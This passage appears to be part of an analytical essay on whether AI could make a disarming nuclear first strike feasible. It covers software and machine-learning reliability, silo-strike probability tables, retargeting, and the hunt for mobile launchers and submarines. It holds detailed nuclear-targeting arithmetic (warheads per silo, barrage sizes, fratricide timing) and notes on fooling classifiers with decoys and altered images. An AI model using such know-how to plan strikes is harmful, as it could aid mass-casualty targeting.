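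American missile-defence simulation also falls short of its potential. DOT&E reports that testers still lack an independently approved model of the Patriot and properly checked models of the debris left after an intercept. Such models have to be checked against flight-test data, so simulation cannot replace flight tests. In fiscal year 2024 the Missile Defense Agency stopped funding a digital simulation of the whole missile-defence system, and DOT&E says nobody can fully assess the system without one.

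Formal proof covers every case that its assumptions allow, including cases that no tester would think to try. Proofs have advanced considerably since Parnas dismissed them in 1985. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported in *seL4* a proof that the core of an operating system, about 8,700 lines of code, met its specification. A proof could have exposed the Patriot's clock error if the specification had required the clock to stay accurate for 100 hours. But the designers expected short runs and might well have specified eight hours, a requirement the program would have met.

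Engineers can also test the parts separately, which is cheaper than firing whole missiles. If a weapon has five parts that each work 99.9% of the time, and they fail independently, the weapon works about 99.5% of the time. Sherman describes tests of the PAC-2's warhead, fuse and software, and tests that connected real hardware to simulated flights. The fuse tests covered a range of closing speeds, but the Israeli defence analyst Reuven Pedatzur told Congress that the fuse worked poorly at the speeds at which Patriots and Al-Husseins met. Tests of parts also miss faults in the connections between them. A preliminary trial in fiscal year 2025 exposed many such problems before the Missile Defense Agency began its formal ground tests.

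Redundancy means having more than one way to do a job. Two interceptors that each have a 70% chance of stopping a missile have a 91% chance together if their failures are independent. Patriot crews usually fired two interceptors at each Scud. The second protected against a faulty motor in the first, but not against errors in the radar and software they shared, which could not reliably distinguish a warhead from debris.

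To reduce shared software errors, the Eastport Study Group proposed having different teams write the same program. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the idea in 1986 by having students separately write 27 versions of a program that decided whether to launch an interceptor. In a million simulated cases, different versions failed on the same inputs much more often than chance would explain, because some parts of a problem are hard for everybody. Redundancy still helps, but nobody can assume how much, and Butler and Finelli used such results to argue that engineers cannot simply multiply the failure rates of separate versions together.

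Experience in conventional wars is the strongest of these substitutes because the enemy is real and resists. THAAD made its first combat intercept in January 2022, when the United Arab Emirates used it against Houthi missiles. American destroyers have since fired at Iranian missiles heading for Israel, and THAAD has helped defend Israel against Iranian and Houthi attacks. DOT&E says the Missile Defense Agency's study of these battles was highly valuable and led to better software. It also warns that THAAD's updates need operational testing, since the older version achieved the combat successes.

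Interceptors' wartime performance remains difficult to assess independently. Patriots have defended Ukraine against Russian missiles, but DOT&E says it has no access to the Army's data on how well they performed. An interceptor's success in war is also little evidence of how well software would find submarines or choose nuclear targets. A country can practise some counterforce tasks, such as tracking mobile launchers, in a conventional war, but the enemy may save its best methods of hiding for its nuclear forces.

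### Programs that learn from examples

Machine learning makes a test record harder to interpret because the program's behaviour depends on the examples it learned from. Counterforce software has the same shortage of real examples as software for detecting a nuclear attack, so developers would have to combine data from peacetime observations, exercises, conventional wars and simulations.

Herbert Lin, who wrote about Star Wars software in 1985, argued forty years later in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that machine learning finds patterns in existing data and copes no better than people with dangers that nobody has imagined. He added that people can recognise a bad output only if they can compare it with the truth. For a program that locates hidden launchers, the truth might be known only after the strike. Engineers also usually cannot trace how an advanced program reaches its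 output, so reading the code is a poor substitute for the missing tests.

During NORAD's false alarm of November 1979, the satellites' direct data showed no launches, so Lin's view that an AI system combining all the warning data would almost certainly have reported a real attack seems too strong. But a program trained on simulated attacks would be especially easy to fool with a more complete simulation, because the simulation would contain exactly what the program had learned to look for.

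Learned programs often do worse on unfamiliar inputs, even when the change is small. Benjamin Recht and colleagues, in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), collected new photographs by closely following the method behind a standard image-recognition test. Programs that had done well on the original photographs lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy on the new ones. Later programs trained on far more varied pictures lose less, which is reason for optimism where such pictures exist, but an enemy's wartime camouflage may not appear in any training set.

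Retraining a program can change its behaviour in cases unrelated to the reason for the update, so the developers need to repeat much of the old test series. After a conventional patch, which might change a few lines, engineers can concentrate their tests on whatever those lines affect.

Tests of general-purpose AI show that the length of task a system can complete can fall sharply as the required reliability rises. METR, a research organisation, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long a task an AI system can complete at a given success rate. In November 2025 it estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person about 4 hours and 49 minutes. At an 80% success rate, the figure was 27 minutes, less than a tenth as long. Newer models can do longer tasks, but the 50% figure is still a poor guide to what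 a model can do dependably.

Extending the smooth curve that METR fits to its results would put Claude Opus 4.5's 99% success rate at tasks of about seven seconds. This figure depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve, so it is more a warning against extrapolation than a measurement. METR's tasks are also not military tests. A program built for one narrow military job might be much more reliable at it, but its developers would have to show this by testing it on that job against an opponent trying to make it fail.

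## A calculated strike on missile silos

A missile silo is an underground concrete tube with a heavy door on top. It cannot move, and an attacker usually knows where it is, so finding it doesn't require machine learning. The attacker can calculate how many warheads to send from the number of silos and an estimate of how often one warhead succeeds, but small failure rates add up quickly when the attacker has to destroy every silo.

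Suppose a country has 300 silos, and each warhead has a 90% chance of destroying the silo it is aimed at, counting every step from lift-off to detonation. If two warheads are aimed at each silo and failures are independent, both fail 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). On average, three silos survive, and the chance that none survives is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

| Warheads per silo | Total warheads | Silos surviving on average | Chance that none survives |
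|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 30 | practically zero |
| 2 | 600 | 3 | 5% |
| 3 | 900 | 0.3 | 74% |
| 4 | 1,200 | 0.03 | 97% |

The average number of surviving silos can mislead. With three warheads per silo, the average is 0.3, which would be rounded to zero in a briefing, but about one attack in four would leave at least one silo intact.

The result also depends heavily on the 90% figure. If the true figure is 85%, three warheads per silo give a 36% chance of destroying every silo instead of 74%, and four give 86% instead of 97%. An attacker therefore needs to know its weapons' reliability to within a few percentage points, which takes a great many realistic tests.

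### Soviet warheads and Minuteman silos

In the autumn of 1977 the Soviet Union began testing a more accurate guidance system. Simple calculations then suggested that 2,000 Soviet warheads could destroy nearly 90% of the 1,000 silos holding America's Minuteman missiles. This "window of vulnerability" became the main argument for a new generation of American missiles.

In *The Uncertainties of a Preemptive Nuclear Attack* (1983), Bunn and Tsipis redid the calculation from the attacker's side. A cautious defender assumes the enemy's weapons will work well, whereas a cautious attacker has to consider the worst plausible result. Bunn and Tsipis complained that American assessments rarely took the attacker's doubts into account.

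A Soviet half-megaton warhead had to explode within about 300 metres of a Minuteman silo to destroy it. Analysts measure a missile's precision by its circular error probable (CEP), the radius of the circle around the average point of impact within which half the warheads land. For the Soviet SS-19 missile, the estimate was 250 metres. If the warheads scatter evenly around the target, the chance that one lands within a distance *R* is

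1 − 0.5^((*R*/CEP)²),

which comes to 63% when *R* is 300 metres. Two warheads would destroy the silo 86% of the time, the source of the "nearly 90%". But that figure assumes missiles that never break down. Bunn and Tsipis thought 75% reliability more plausible, which lowers the result to 72%. They then asked what would happen if other estimates were slightly wrong.

| Assumption | Silos destroyed |
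|---|---|
| Two warheads per silo, 75% reliability | 72% |
| CEP 10% larger than estimated | 66% |
| Reliability 10% lower | 67% |
| Explosive effect 25% weaker | 66% |
| Silos 20% harder | 68% |
| First explosions disturb the second wave | 65% |
| The same, and surviving missiles escape between the waves | 56% |
| All the unfavourable changes, but no escapes | 45% |

These margins reflected how little anyone could test. The Soviet Union flew most of its test missiles 6,500 kilometres, while many wartime routes would have been nearly 10,000. American tests ended at Kwajalein, a Pacific atoll with some of the calmest weather in the world. Gravity also varies from place to place, and a missile's instruments cannot measure it, so the guidance computer relies on a gravity map loaded before launch. Tests over one route do not check the map for another. No one had ever exposed a silo to a nuclear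 explosion. An attack would also have required several hundred people to do their jobs on time in circumstances nobody had experienced.

Warheads can also destroy one another, an effect called fratricide. If two arrive at a silo together, radiation from the first explosion ruins the second warhead. If the second arrives a little later, it meets a fireball, violent winds and debris. At six kilometres per second, a collision with a particle of a few grams would probably destroy it. Large particles can take up to 20 minutes to fall, and after ten minutes the clouds from neighbouring silos merge and cover the whole missile field. Bunn and Tsipis assumed that a second wave ten minutes after the first would lose only 5% of its warheads and some accuracy. They called this assumption conservative and admitted that nobody had tested the effect.

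Waiting for the dust to settle gives the defender time to fire. If a quarter of the first wave's missiles fail, at least a quarter of the silos are untouched, and the defender can launch the missiles in them before the second wave arrives. Dust is much less of a hazard to a missile rising slowly from its silo than to a warhead descending at high speed. The attacker could try to prevent the escape by exploding more warheads over the field at intervals, a tactic called pindown, but that would use even more weapons.

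The attacker also faced a timing problem in striking the whole American force. Soviet submarine missiles could reach bomber bases in about 15 minutes but were too inaccurate to destroy silos. Land-based missiles could destroy silos but took half an hour. The first explosions at the bomber bases would therefore have come at least 15 minutes before those at the silos.

Bunn and Tsipis concluded that a Soviet planner could not reasonably count on destroying much more than half the silos. Aiming a third warhead at each silo would have raised their pessimistic figure only from 45% to 57%. The Soviets would have used 1,000 more warheads to destroy about another 250 American warheads. Every figure in their table is far too low for a disarming strike.

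They did not expect this to last. If the CEP halved, more than 80% of the silos would be destroyed even with unfavourable variations and some fratricide. They also foresaw submarine missiles accurate enough to attack silos, which would remove much of the timing problem. According to the blogger pimpale in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a secret American study found the same year that, under generous assumptions, the new MX missile might allow the United States to destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos.

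### The 2006 model of a strike on Russia

The political scientists Lieber and Press argued in *The End of MAD?* (2006) that the nuclear balance had shifted so far since the Cold War that the United States was close to being able to disarm Russia or China with a first strike. MAD, or mutual assured destruction, is the condition in which both sides have a second-strike capability. Lieber and Press called escape from this condition "nuclear primacy" and tested for it with a simple model of an attack on Russia, which had a larger arsenal than China. *Speaking of nuclear primacy* (2006), a response on the website russianforces.org, points out that by a disarming strike they meant one that destroys every Russian strategic launcher.

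The modelled attack sent 2,890 American warheads against 799 targets, an average of 3.6 per target. It was a surprise attack in peacetime, with Russian submarines in port, mobile missiles in their garrisons and bombers gathered at a few airfields. American forces were fully ready, and Russia had not noticed their preparations. Lieber and Press also assumed that Russia would not fire before the first warheads landed, since its warning system would probably not give its leaders enough time to respond. They thought the strike had a reasonable chance of success under those conditions but would probably fail against a Russian force already on alert.

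In a shorter article for *Foreign Affairs*, they also wrote that the attack still destroyed the whole Russian force if American weapons were 20% less accurate than expected, or only 70% reliable, or if Russian silos were 50% harder. These differences are larger than the ones that troubled the Soviet planner of 1983, but the attack still worked because it used more warheads per target and more accurate ones.

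The articles caused an outcry in Russia. Safranchuk (2006), in *Beyond MAD*, reports that Russian commentators considered the thesis illogical, methodologically doubtful and irresponsible. *The Short Shadow of U.S. Primacy?* (Lantis, Sauer and colleagues, 2007) contains letters of reply from American and European scholars and an answer from Lieber and Press. Much of the exchange concerns whether a small risk of retaliation would deter a government, rather than whether the strike would work.

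James Wirtz of the Naval Postgraduate School made the most direct criticism of the model. He argued that its assumptions determined the result in advance, because the United States already has a disarming strike if Russia cannot fire before the warheads land and all its forces are in known places. He also thought the scenario was politically inconsistent. No American leader would have a reason to take such a risk in quiet times, and although a crisis might provide one, Russia would probably have sent some submarines to sea and moved some mobile missiles out of their garrisons. Finally, the attack did not target Russian command posts and could last several days if bombers flew repeated missions, which might give surviving officers time to organise an uncoordinated retaliation.

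Lieber and Press replied that great powers rarely leave their forces open to surprise attack and that Russia had particular reason to worry because Germany had surprised it in June 1941. They argued that dispersal might not protect Russia for much longer, because its submarine crews were losing their skills and the United States was getting better at tracking submarines and mobile launchers. Wirtz had also accused them of assuming that American weapons would work perfectly. They answered that they had tested many values for reliability and accuracy and published the results.

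They were right on that last point. But lowering every weapon's reliability in a model only adds scattered missile failures, and extra warheads can make up for those but not for a loss of surprise. If Russian officers have a one-in-ten chance of detecting the attack and firing, the strike has at most a 90% chance of success, however good the missiles are. Wirtz's objection to the warning assumption was therefore more damaging than his objection about perfect weapons, and the reply covers it in much less detail.

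### Fewer misses, as many breakdowns

Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, extended the argument beyond Russia and China. States have traditionally protected their nuclear weapons by hardening or hiding them. Lieber and Press contend that accurate weapons have undercut hardening and that remote sensing has undercut hiding. They conclude that the United States should improve its counterforce weapons and avoid reducing its arsenal.

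To see the effect of accuracy, suppose a later missile has the SS-19's warhead and 75% reliability but half its CEP, 125 metres instead of 250.

| Result of firing one warhead at a silo | CEP 250 m | CEP 125 m |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks down | 25% | 25% |
| Works but misses | 28% | 1% |
| Destroys the silo | 47% | 74% |

Misses have almost disappeared. A further 10% error in the estimated CEP would reduce the 74% only to 72%, so the 1983 doubts about accuracy would hardly matter. Fratricide would also matter less. Nearly every warhead that explodes would destroy its silo, so a second would be needed mainly where the first had failed to explode and so had raised no dust. Dust from explosions at neighbouring silos could still be a problem.

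Missiles still break down at the same rate, and these failures now account for nearly all the surviving silos. Lieber and Press therefore emphasize rapid retargeting, which means reprogramming other missiles to replace those that fail. Accuracy and retargeting together answer much of what Bunn and Tsipis said about silos. Both depend on computers, however, and do not protect an attacker from an error that affects every missile.

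### One fault for the whole salvo

Independent failures are scattered across the target list, and the table of 300 silos shows that extra warheads deal with them well. Now suppose there is also a 2% chance of a shared fault that spoils the entire attack. Each result has to be multiplied by 0.98:

| Warheads per silo | Independent failures only | With a 2% shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 5% |
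| 3 | 74% | 73% |
| 4 | 97% | 95% |
| 5 | 99.7% | 97.7% |
| Any larger number | approaches 100% | never above 98% |

With two warheads per silo, the shared fault hardly matters, because the attack would almost certainly leave some silos intact anyway. With five, it causes most of the remaining risk. As an attacker gets better at dealing with ordinary failures, its chance of success depends more on the shared fault, which extra warheads cannot fix.

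Bunn and Tsipis described a physical version of this problem. They distinguished the random scatter of warheads from "bias", the distance between the target and the average point of impact. Warheads can share a bias because silos in the same field may have the same mapping error, and missiles launched from neighbouring silos pass through nearly the same gravity. If errors are independent, the average result of 2,000 warheads is predictable, but if the error is completely shared, the result is as uncertain as a single roll of a die. A bias under 100 metres would hardly have affected the Soviet attack, but one of about 280 metres would have cut the share of silos destroyed from 72% to 50%.

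Greater accuracy makes a hit more likely when the bias is small but less likely when it is large. If every set of coordinates is wrong by 500 metres, about one in ten working warheads with a 250-metre CEP would still land within 300 metres of its silo by chance. With a 125-metre CEP, only about one in 50 would.

Missiles can share mechanical faults too. Bunn and Tsipis mention a new American warhead, built for the Minuteman III, whose first three test explosions were much weaker than predicted. The fourth reached full power only after designers changed the warhead. A fault in the design would have weakened every warhead of that type. But it appeared from the first test, as physical design faults serious enough to ruin a whole force typically do. Faults such as a cracked seal or a worn bearing usually depend on how each part was made and stored, so they tend to affect only a few missiles at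 a time.

Software copies do not vary in this way. If 300 missiles run the same program and receive the same kind of input, an error that stops one can stop all of them, as happened to the F-22s over the Pacific. An error that appears only under an untested condition, such as hundreds of launches within a few minutes, could affect every missile at once. The missiles also share data, including target coordinates, the gravity map and a launch plan that spaces out arrival times to avoid fratricide. Engineers may install an update across the whole force, and a weakness that an intruder finds in one copy also exists in the others.

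Because every copy of the program is the same, engineers can learn something about all of them by testing one, and a correction made before the attack can remove a fault from the whole force. A well-tested program may therefore fail less often than a rocket motor, but its failures are more likely to affect more than one missile.

The attacker could divide the work between two types of missile with separate software. Suppose each silo receives two warheads of each type, and each type has its own 2% chance of failing completely. The chance that the whole force fails falls from 2% to 0.04%. But the chance that no silo survives also falls, from 95% to 93%, because either type can now fail, and the other type's two warheads per silo are too few to reliably destroy every silo. With four warheads of each type per silo, the chance that no silo survives would rise to 99.8%, but that takes 2,400 warheads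 for 300 silos. It also requires the two types to have no common fault. If both use the same wrong coordinates, for example, the chance of success is again limited by the original ceiling.

The 2% in these examples is invented, and a real attacker would struggle to find the true number. To show with 95% confidence that a shared fault occurs no more than 2% of the time, the attacker would need to run 149 trials of the entire attack without seeing one. Firing 149 missiles one at a time would not be enough, because those tests would miss any fault that appears only when all the missiles fly together.

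### Replacing the missiles that fail

Retargeting is the closest thing to an operational fix in an attack on silos. The attacker detects that a missile has failed and, instead of repairing it, loads its target into a spare missile and fires the spare.

The attacker could use far fewer warheads if the 10% of failures in the 300-silo example all happened soon after launch, where it could see them. It would fire 300 warheads, of which about 30 would fail. It would then send 30 replacements, of which about three would fail, and then three more. After one further round, every silo would have had up to four attempts, so the chance that none survives would again be 97%. The attacker would have used about 333 warheads instead of 1,200.

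Some real failures would become visible only later. A missile's main engines burn for the first three to five minutes, and a motor that explodes or shuts down then is easy to notice. A warhead with a faulty fuse appears normal until it fails to explode half an hour after launch. Suppose that, of the 10% failure rate, eight percentage points are early failures and two are late ones. Even if the attacker could replace every early failure, getting one missile per silo past that stage would leave six or seven silos intact on average. Two per silo, with the same replacements, would use about 650 warheads and have an 87% chance of destroying every silo, while three per silo without retargeting would use 900 and have a 74% chance. Retargeting therefore gives a higher chance of success with fewer warheads, but the attacker still needs duplicates to cover the late failures.

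The reports have to be accurate. If the attacker overlooks one early failure in ten, about three of the 30 failed missiles go unreplaced and three silos survive, as many as with two warheads per silo and no retargeting. The opposite error, reporting a working missile as failed, wastes a spare and sends two warheads to the same silo without a plan for keeping them apart. In a salvo of hundreds, people or software must also match each failure to its target within minutes. People could do this for a handful of missiles, but with 30 failures among 300 launches, they would almost certainly be approving a list that software had drawn up.

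The replacements also arrive late. If the engines burn for five minutes and the attacker needs two more to confirm the failure, reprogram a spare and launch it, the replacement lands seven minutes after the original would have. By then, warheads have exploded at the neighbouring silos. Minuteman silos are roughly eight kilometres apart, so the replacement may have to pass through debris that the original would have avoided. A second round of replacements would arrive another seven minutes later. Late replacements would matter mainly against a defender that waited to launch its missiles.

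Submarine missiles with a 15-minute flight could make up the delay. A spare launched at minute 15 would arrive with the first wave at minute 30, which leaves time to detect an early failure and choose a replacement. The submarine would have to receive the new target over its one-way radio link and could not confirm receipt over that link. But the link could still carry a short code that selects a target from a list already on board.

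The most serious limit is that failure reports do not reveal errors in the plan or the data. If the targeting program has placed all 300 silos 500 metres from their true positions, the reports will be accurate but list only the 30 missiles that broke down, and the attacker will replace those 30 using the same wrong coordinates.

An attacker could reduce this risk by having a separate team check every target before the attack, using its own software and maps. Silos don't move, so the team could take months. But during the attack the retargeting program has to make new assignments within minutes, and any independent check has to be finished in that time without relying on the same software or target file.

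## Finding mobile launchers and submarines with machine learning

Russia and China keep part of their long-range missile forces on trucks called road-mobile launchers, which, unlike silos, can move within minutes. The major nuclear powers also send missiles to sea in submarines. To destroy these weapons, an attacker has to find each one and track it until a warhead arrives.

Machine learning matters more for finding mobile launchers and submarines than for aiming at silos. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told the podcast 80,000 Hours that the United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can process. Photographs of Chinese launchers are easy to find because China parades them through Beijing, but developers lack wartime examples, and parade photographs can't replace those. Software that picked out likely launchers could shrink the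 area analysts have to search and the area missiles have to hit, possibly by orders of magnitude.

### Six steps to a destroyed launcher

| Step | What the attacker has to do | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Notice an object on the ground | Cloud, a tunnel, or no satellite overhead |
| Identify | Tell a launcher from other vehicles | The launcher looks like an ordinary lorry |
| Track | Follow it as it moves | It enters a tunnel and a different vehicle comes out |
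| Pass on the location | Get the position to a weapon that can use it | The missile has already left |
| Strike | Hit the place where the launcher is now | The launcher has driven away |
| Confirm | Learn whether the strike worked | A burning decoy looks like a burning launcher |

If each of the first five steps works 95% of the time, the attacker destroys about 77% of the launchers. To destroy 95% of them, the attacker needs each step to work 99% of the time. Confirming a strike does not itself destroy any launchers, but the attacker needs to do it to know which ones to attack again.

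Detection depends first on what satellites can see. Their cameras need daylight and fairly clear skies. In *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, Fetter and Sankaran (2024) estimate that these conditions coincide over land about 30% of the time. Using a year of hourly weather data for two American submarine bases and two bomber bases, they found that cameras in space could have photographed all four at once less than 1% of the time.

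Radar works at night and through cloud. In 2007 the Congressional Budget Office studied a fleet of 21 radar satellites for tracking mobile launchers, which would have cost $33 billion to $46 billion to design and build. The fleet could have imaged a given area only 20% to 40% of the time. Raising that to 75% would have taken 88 satellites, with each extra one costing roughly $1 billion.

Commercial radar satellites now cost $5 million to $10 million each and can produce sharper images than the satellites in the 2007 study, but each surveys ground about 100 times more slowly. Surveying ground as fast as one satellite of the older design would take a hundred of them, costing $500 million to $1 billion, so the saving on the satellites themselves is smaller than the price of each one suggests. But launches have become far cheaper, and Fetter and Sankaran think hundreds or thousands of small radar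 satellites could watch the ground persistently.

### What half an hour costs

Suppose a satellite locates a launcher at the moment a missile takes off towards it. If the missile takes 30 minutes to arrive and the launcher can drive at 40 km/h, the launcher could by then be anywhere within 20 km of where it was seen, an area of about 1,250 square kilometres.

The attacker can cover the whole circle with warheads, a tactic called a barrage. The table assumes that one warhead destroys any launcher within 3 km. The figures for open country are minimums, because round blast areas must overlap to leave no gaps.

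| Delay | Distance driven | Possible area | Warheads for a single road | Warheads for open country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 7 km | 140 km² | 3 | 5 |
| 15 minutes | 10 km | 310 km² | 4 | 12 |
| 30 minutes | 20 km | 1,250 km² | 7 | 45 |
| 42 minutes | 28 km | 2,460 km² | 10 | 88 |

These results are close to Fetter and Sankaran's estimate of up to a dozen warheads for a launcher confined to one road and at least several dozen for one that can choose between roads or drive off-road. Attacking 100 launchers with 45 warheads each would take 4,500 warheads, far more than the 2,890 in Lieber and Press's modelled attack on the whole Russian force.

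The last row adds 12 minutes for aiming the missiles. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (Long and Green, 2015) cites a 1988 analysis in which improved procedures cut the time to retarget ten Minuteman missiles to just under 12 minutes. The Air Force has upgraded the system since then, but the row still illustrates the effect of a short delay. The area a target could have reached grows with the square of the delay, so 12 extra minutes nearly double the number of warheads needed to cover it.

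The circle is a worst case because crews often move in short bursts and then hide. A single accurate warhead could destroy a launcher that stayed parked, but the attacker has to fire before it knows whether the launcher will move.

Correcting the missile's aim in flight would help a great deal. According to Fetter and Sankaran, the United States has avoided this for its nuclear missiles because it fears that an enemy could interfere with the messages and perhaps even divert a warhead. Existing warheads cannot manoeuvre after the missile releases them, about ten minutes after launch, so even with a perfect radio link, the targeted launcher would have about 20 minutes to drive.

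### Five launchers left over

Suppose software has a 95% chance of finding each of 100 launchers. It will miss five on average, and the chance that it finds all 100 is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. To have a 95% chance of finding them all, it would need a 99.95% chance of finding each one.

This assumes that the misses are independent, but one type of radar-blocking netting could hide most of the launchers at once.

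Developers can make a program miss fewer launchers by lowering the score a vehicle needs to be reported as one, but the program will then mistake more lorries for launchers. Fetter and Sankaran warn that a program that mistook other vehicles for launchers only 0.01% of the time could still produce about 100 false targets for every real one. That ratio implies a million other vehicles for each launcher, or fewer vehicles checked many times. At the same error rate, checking each vehicle once in a country with 100 launchers and ten million other vehicles would produce 1,000 false targets, or ten for every launcher.

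Analysts could check the results, but 100 of them dividing up the 1,100 candidates and spending two minutes on each would need 22 minutes. A moving launcher would by then be almost 15 km away. A second program using a different kind of sensor could check faster. If its errors were unrelated to those of the first, it would remove nearly all the false targets but also discard some real launchers.

### Hunting launchers in past wars

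Sceptics usually cite the 1991 Gulf War, when coalition aircraft flew about 1,500 sorties against Iraq's mobile Scud launchers and nobody could confirm that they had destroyed any.

Long and Green consider the hunt for Iraq's Scuds a misleading comparison. The United States had not mapped the Scuds' launch sites and hiding places before the war, whereas it studied Soviet mobile missiles for years. Iraqi crews received orders by landline or courier, so American listeners had little to intercept. The aircraft carried conventional bombs, which require a much more exact location than nuclear warheads do. The Soviet SS-25, a road-mobile missile, weighs more than 100 tonnes, over twice as much as a Scud, and can use only certain roads. American commanders accepted few risks in the hunt because Iraq's warheads were conventional.

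The lack of preparation is a good reason not to treat 1991 as a forecast. The point about nuclear warheads is also correct, but the barrage table shows how much explosive power it takes to make up for missing information. The argument about couriers is weaker, because a nuclear state that feared interception could use them too. Long and Green reply that slow communications would delay retaliation and give American aircraft more time to find the launchers. The delay would help the attacker only if its aircraft succeeded, since retaliation a day late would still destroy cities.

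The Cold War effort against mobile missiles began in earnest in 1985, when the Reagan administration ordered an urgent programme. One method was to listen to radio traffic. A launcher travels with a command vehicle, a fuel tanker and guards, and their crews may radio one another and headquarters. If a crew reports that it has reached "Location XYZ" and a satellite photographs it in a particular clearing, listeners can identify the clearing the next time they hear the code. Long and Green argue that such methods had real successes, but much of the evidence remains classified. Part of the evidence for the tracking of one Soviet missile carried by rail is a Russian officer's summary of Western press reports.

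The programme also aimed for less than a disarming strike. A declassified history by the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, gives the goal as destroying at least 50% to 75% of the mobile missiles. That would have limited damage substantially, but it would have left 25 to 50 of every 100 launchers. Long and Green take no position on whether an American first strike would ever have worked.

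Israel has had better results than the coalition did in 1991. On the first day of its 2006 war with Hezbollah, its air force destroyed most of the group's longest-range rockets. Israeli aircraft also hunted Iranian launchers during a twelve-day war in June 2025. The Israeli military claimed to have put a large part of the launcher force out of action, but Iran was still firing missiles on the last morning.

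Success over days or weeks is weak evidence that an attacker could succeed within an hour. If aircraft destroy 20% of the remaining launchers each day, 80 out of 100 can still fire after the first day and about 7 after the twelfth. A longer campaign, like the six-week one in 1991, also gives the attacker time to correct mistakes and try again. Fetter and Sankaran doubt that an attacker would have time to adapt in the run-up to a nuclear war.

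### Submarines

Submarines are much harder to find than to hit. A missile submarine on patrol may travel at about 5 knots, or less than 5 km in half an hour. According to pimpale, a one-megaton nuclear depth charge could destroy a modern submarine up to 2.25 miles (3.6 km) away. A few such weapons could therefore cover everywhere the submarine might have gone in that time, if it did not speed up.

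The United States was once good at locating Soviet submarines. Early Soviet submarine missiles had short ranges, so the boats had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to threaten America. The US Navy placed microphones on the seabed to listen in the "deep sound channel", a layer of water where changes in temperature and pressure bend sound back and forth, so it travels hundreds of miles. The microphones gave a rough position, which aircraft and attack submarines then narrowed down. American submarines sometimes trailed a Soviet boat for its entire patrol, and at least three times in 1970 they collided with the boats they were trailing.

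In the 1970s the Soviet Union introduced longer-range missiles and kept its newer submarines near home, in shallow waters guarded by its fleet. The deep sound channel did not help the US Navy there, so it adapted by using ships that towed long arrays of microphones. It also reportedly tapped Soviet undersea cables. Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, later said that he had felt able to do "something quite serious" to the Soviet missile submarines at very short notice. His remark and the other evidence that Long and Green collect make a strong case that these submarines were more vulnerable than most outside analysts believed, though not that the Navy could have sunk them all.

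That advantage has probably shrunk. pimpale quotes a retired senior Navy intelligence officer who said in 2018 that the United States could not be highly certain of finding China's missile submarines when a crisis began. China's submarines at the time were noisier than Russia's.

AI might help through sensor fusion, which combines weak evidence from different instruments. Suppose one patch of sea in 10,000 contains a submarine, and each of three instruments is ten times as likely to register something over a submarine as over empty water. One detection raises the chance of a submarine to about 1 in 1,000. If the instruments' errors are unrelated, detections by all three raise it to about 1 in 11, which is high enough to justify sending an aircraft. Winter-Levy mentions sonar, magnetic detectors, satellite radar and intercepted signals as possible inputs for such a system.

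But fusion needs some signal to work with, and over most of the ocean there may be none:

- **Radar.** Seawater blocks radar, so a satellite can look only for waves on the surface. Fetter and Sankaran write that a shallow, fast submarine raises waves of 10 to 20 centimetres, which radar might detect if it already knew where to look. A submarine moving at 5 knots at a depth of 100 metres produces no detectable waves.
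- **Magnetism.** A submarine's magnetic field weakens with the cube of distance, so an instrument 1,000 times as sensitive reaches only ten times as far. Conventional detectors can sense a well-protected submarine at a few hundred metres. The best quantum sensors might manage a few kilometres, or 10 km at the theoretical limit, if engineers could remove the much larger natural variations in the Earth's field.
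- **Sound.** Low-frequency sound carries a long way, but modern submarines are very quiet and growing ship traffic makes the sea noisier.

American missile submarines can patrol almost 300 million square kilometres of ocean within range of Russia. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that scanning this area once a day with a 5 km sensor would take 10,000 drones flying continuously, or 100,000 underwater vehicles. A submarine at 5 knots could move more than 200 km between scans. Searching a strait or a guarded area near a Chinese port would be far easier, so the United States has a better chance of finding Chinese submarines than China has of finding American ones.

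A disarming strike could fail if it missed even one submarine, which Winter-Levy says could carry as many as 200 warheads. If an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each of ten submarines at sea, and failures are independent, it will destroy all ten about 60% of the time. The other 40% of the time, at least one submarine will survive with enough weapons to devastate a country.

### Lorries, netting and altered images

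A defender can confuse the search cheaply. Launcher crews can hang netting over roads or park in tunnels, and factories can build decoys that look and move like launchers. Fetter and Sankaran suggest that a state could deploy hundreds of decoy transmitters for each real radio, with the decoys sending messages written by generative AI. At sea, a loudspeaker can play a recording of a submarine, and cheap decoys can imitate or mask a submarine's magnetic field.

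Disguising a launcher may work better than building decoys. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile missile whose vehicle looked exactly like a common lorry. Even the sharpest satellite image could not have distinguished it from the hundreds of thousands of other lorries on Soviet roads. A program trained on images of ordinary launchers would have had no basis for flagging it.

Learned programs can also make errors that no person would. An image classifier combines thousands of small features into a score, and someone who knows how it combines them can calculate which tiny changes to an image will lower the score most. The altered image may look the same to a person but get a different label. Researchers have done this with physical objects too, including stop signs altered to mislead self-driving cars.

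A defender could try to fool an attacker's classifier without having a copy of it, because an alteration that fools one classifier often fools others trained separately. A state could build its own launcher detector, look for a paint pattern that defeats it, and hope that the pattern also defeats the enemy's. The pattern might fail if the enemy combines several sensors or views the launcher from another angle. Developers can train classifiers on altered images to make them harder to fool, but in 2020 researchers broke 13 recently proposed defences of this general kind. Fetter and Sankaran conclude that neither side can count on winning.

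A target-recognition program can fail even when the enemy isn't trying to deceive it. The US Air Force trained an experimental one on data from a sensor viewing a single missile at an angle. When testers gave it data from a sensor looking almost straight down at several missiles, it was right about 25% of the time, but its own estimate was 90%. This was only one program, tested under conditions it had not been trained for, but an attacker's program could fail in the same way if the enemy did something new.

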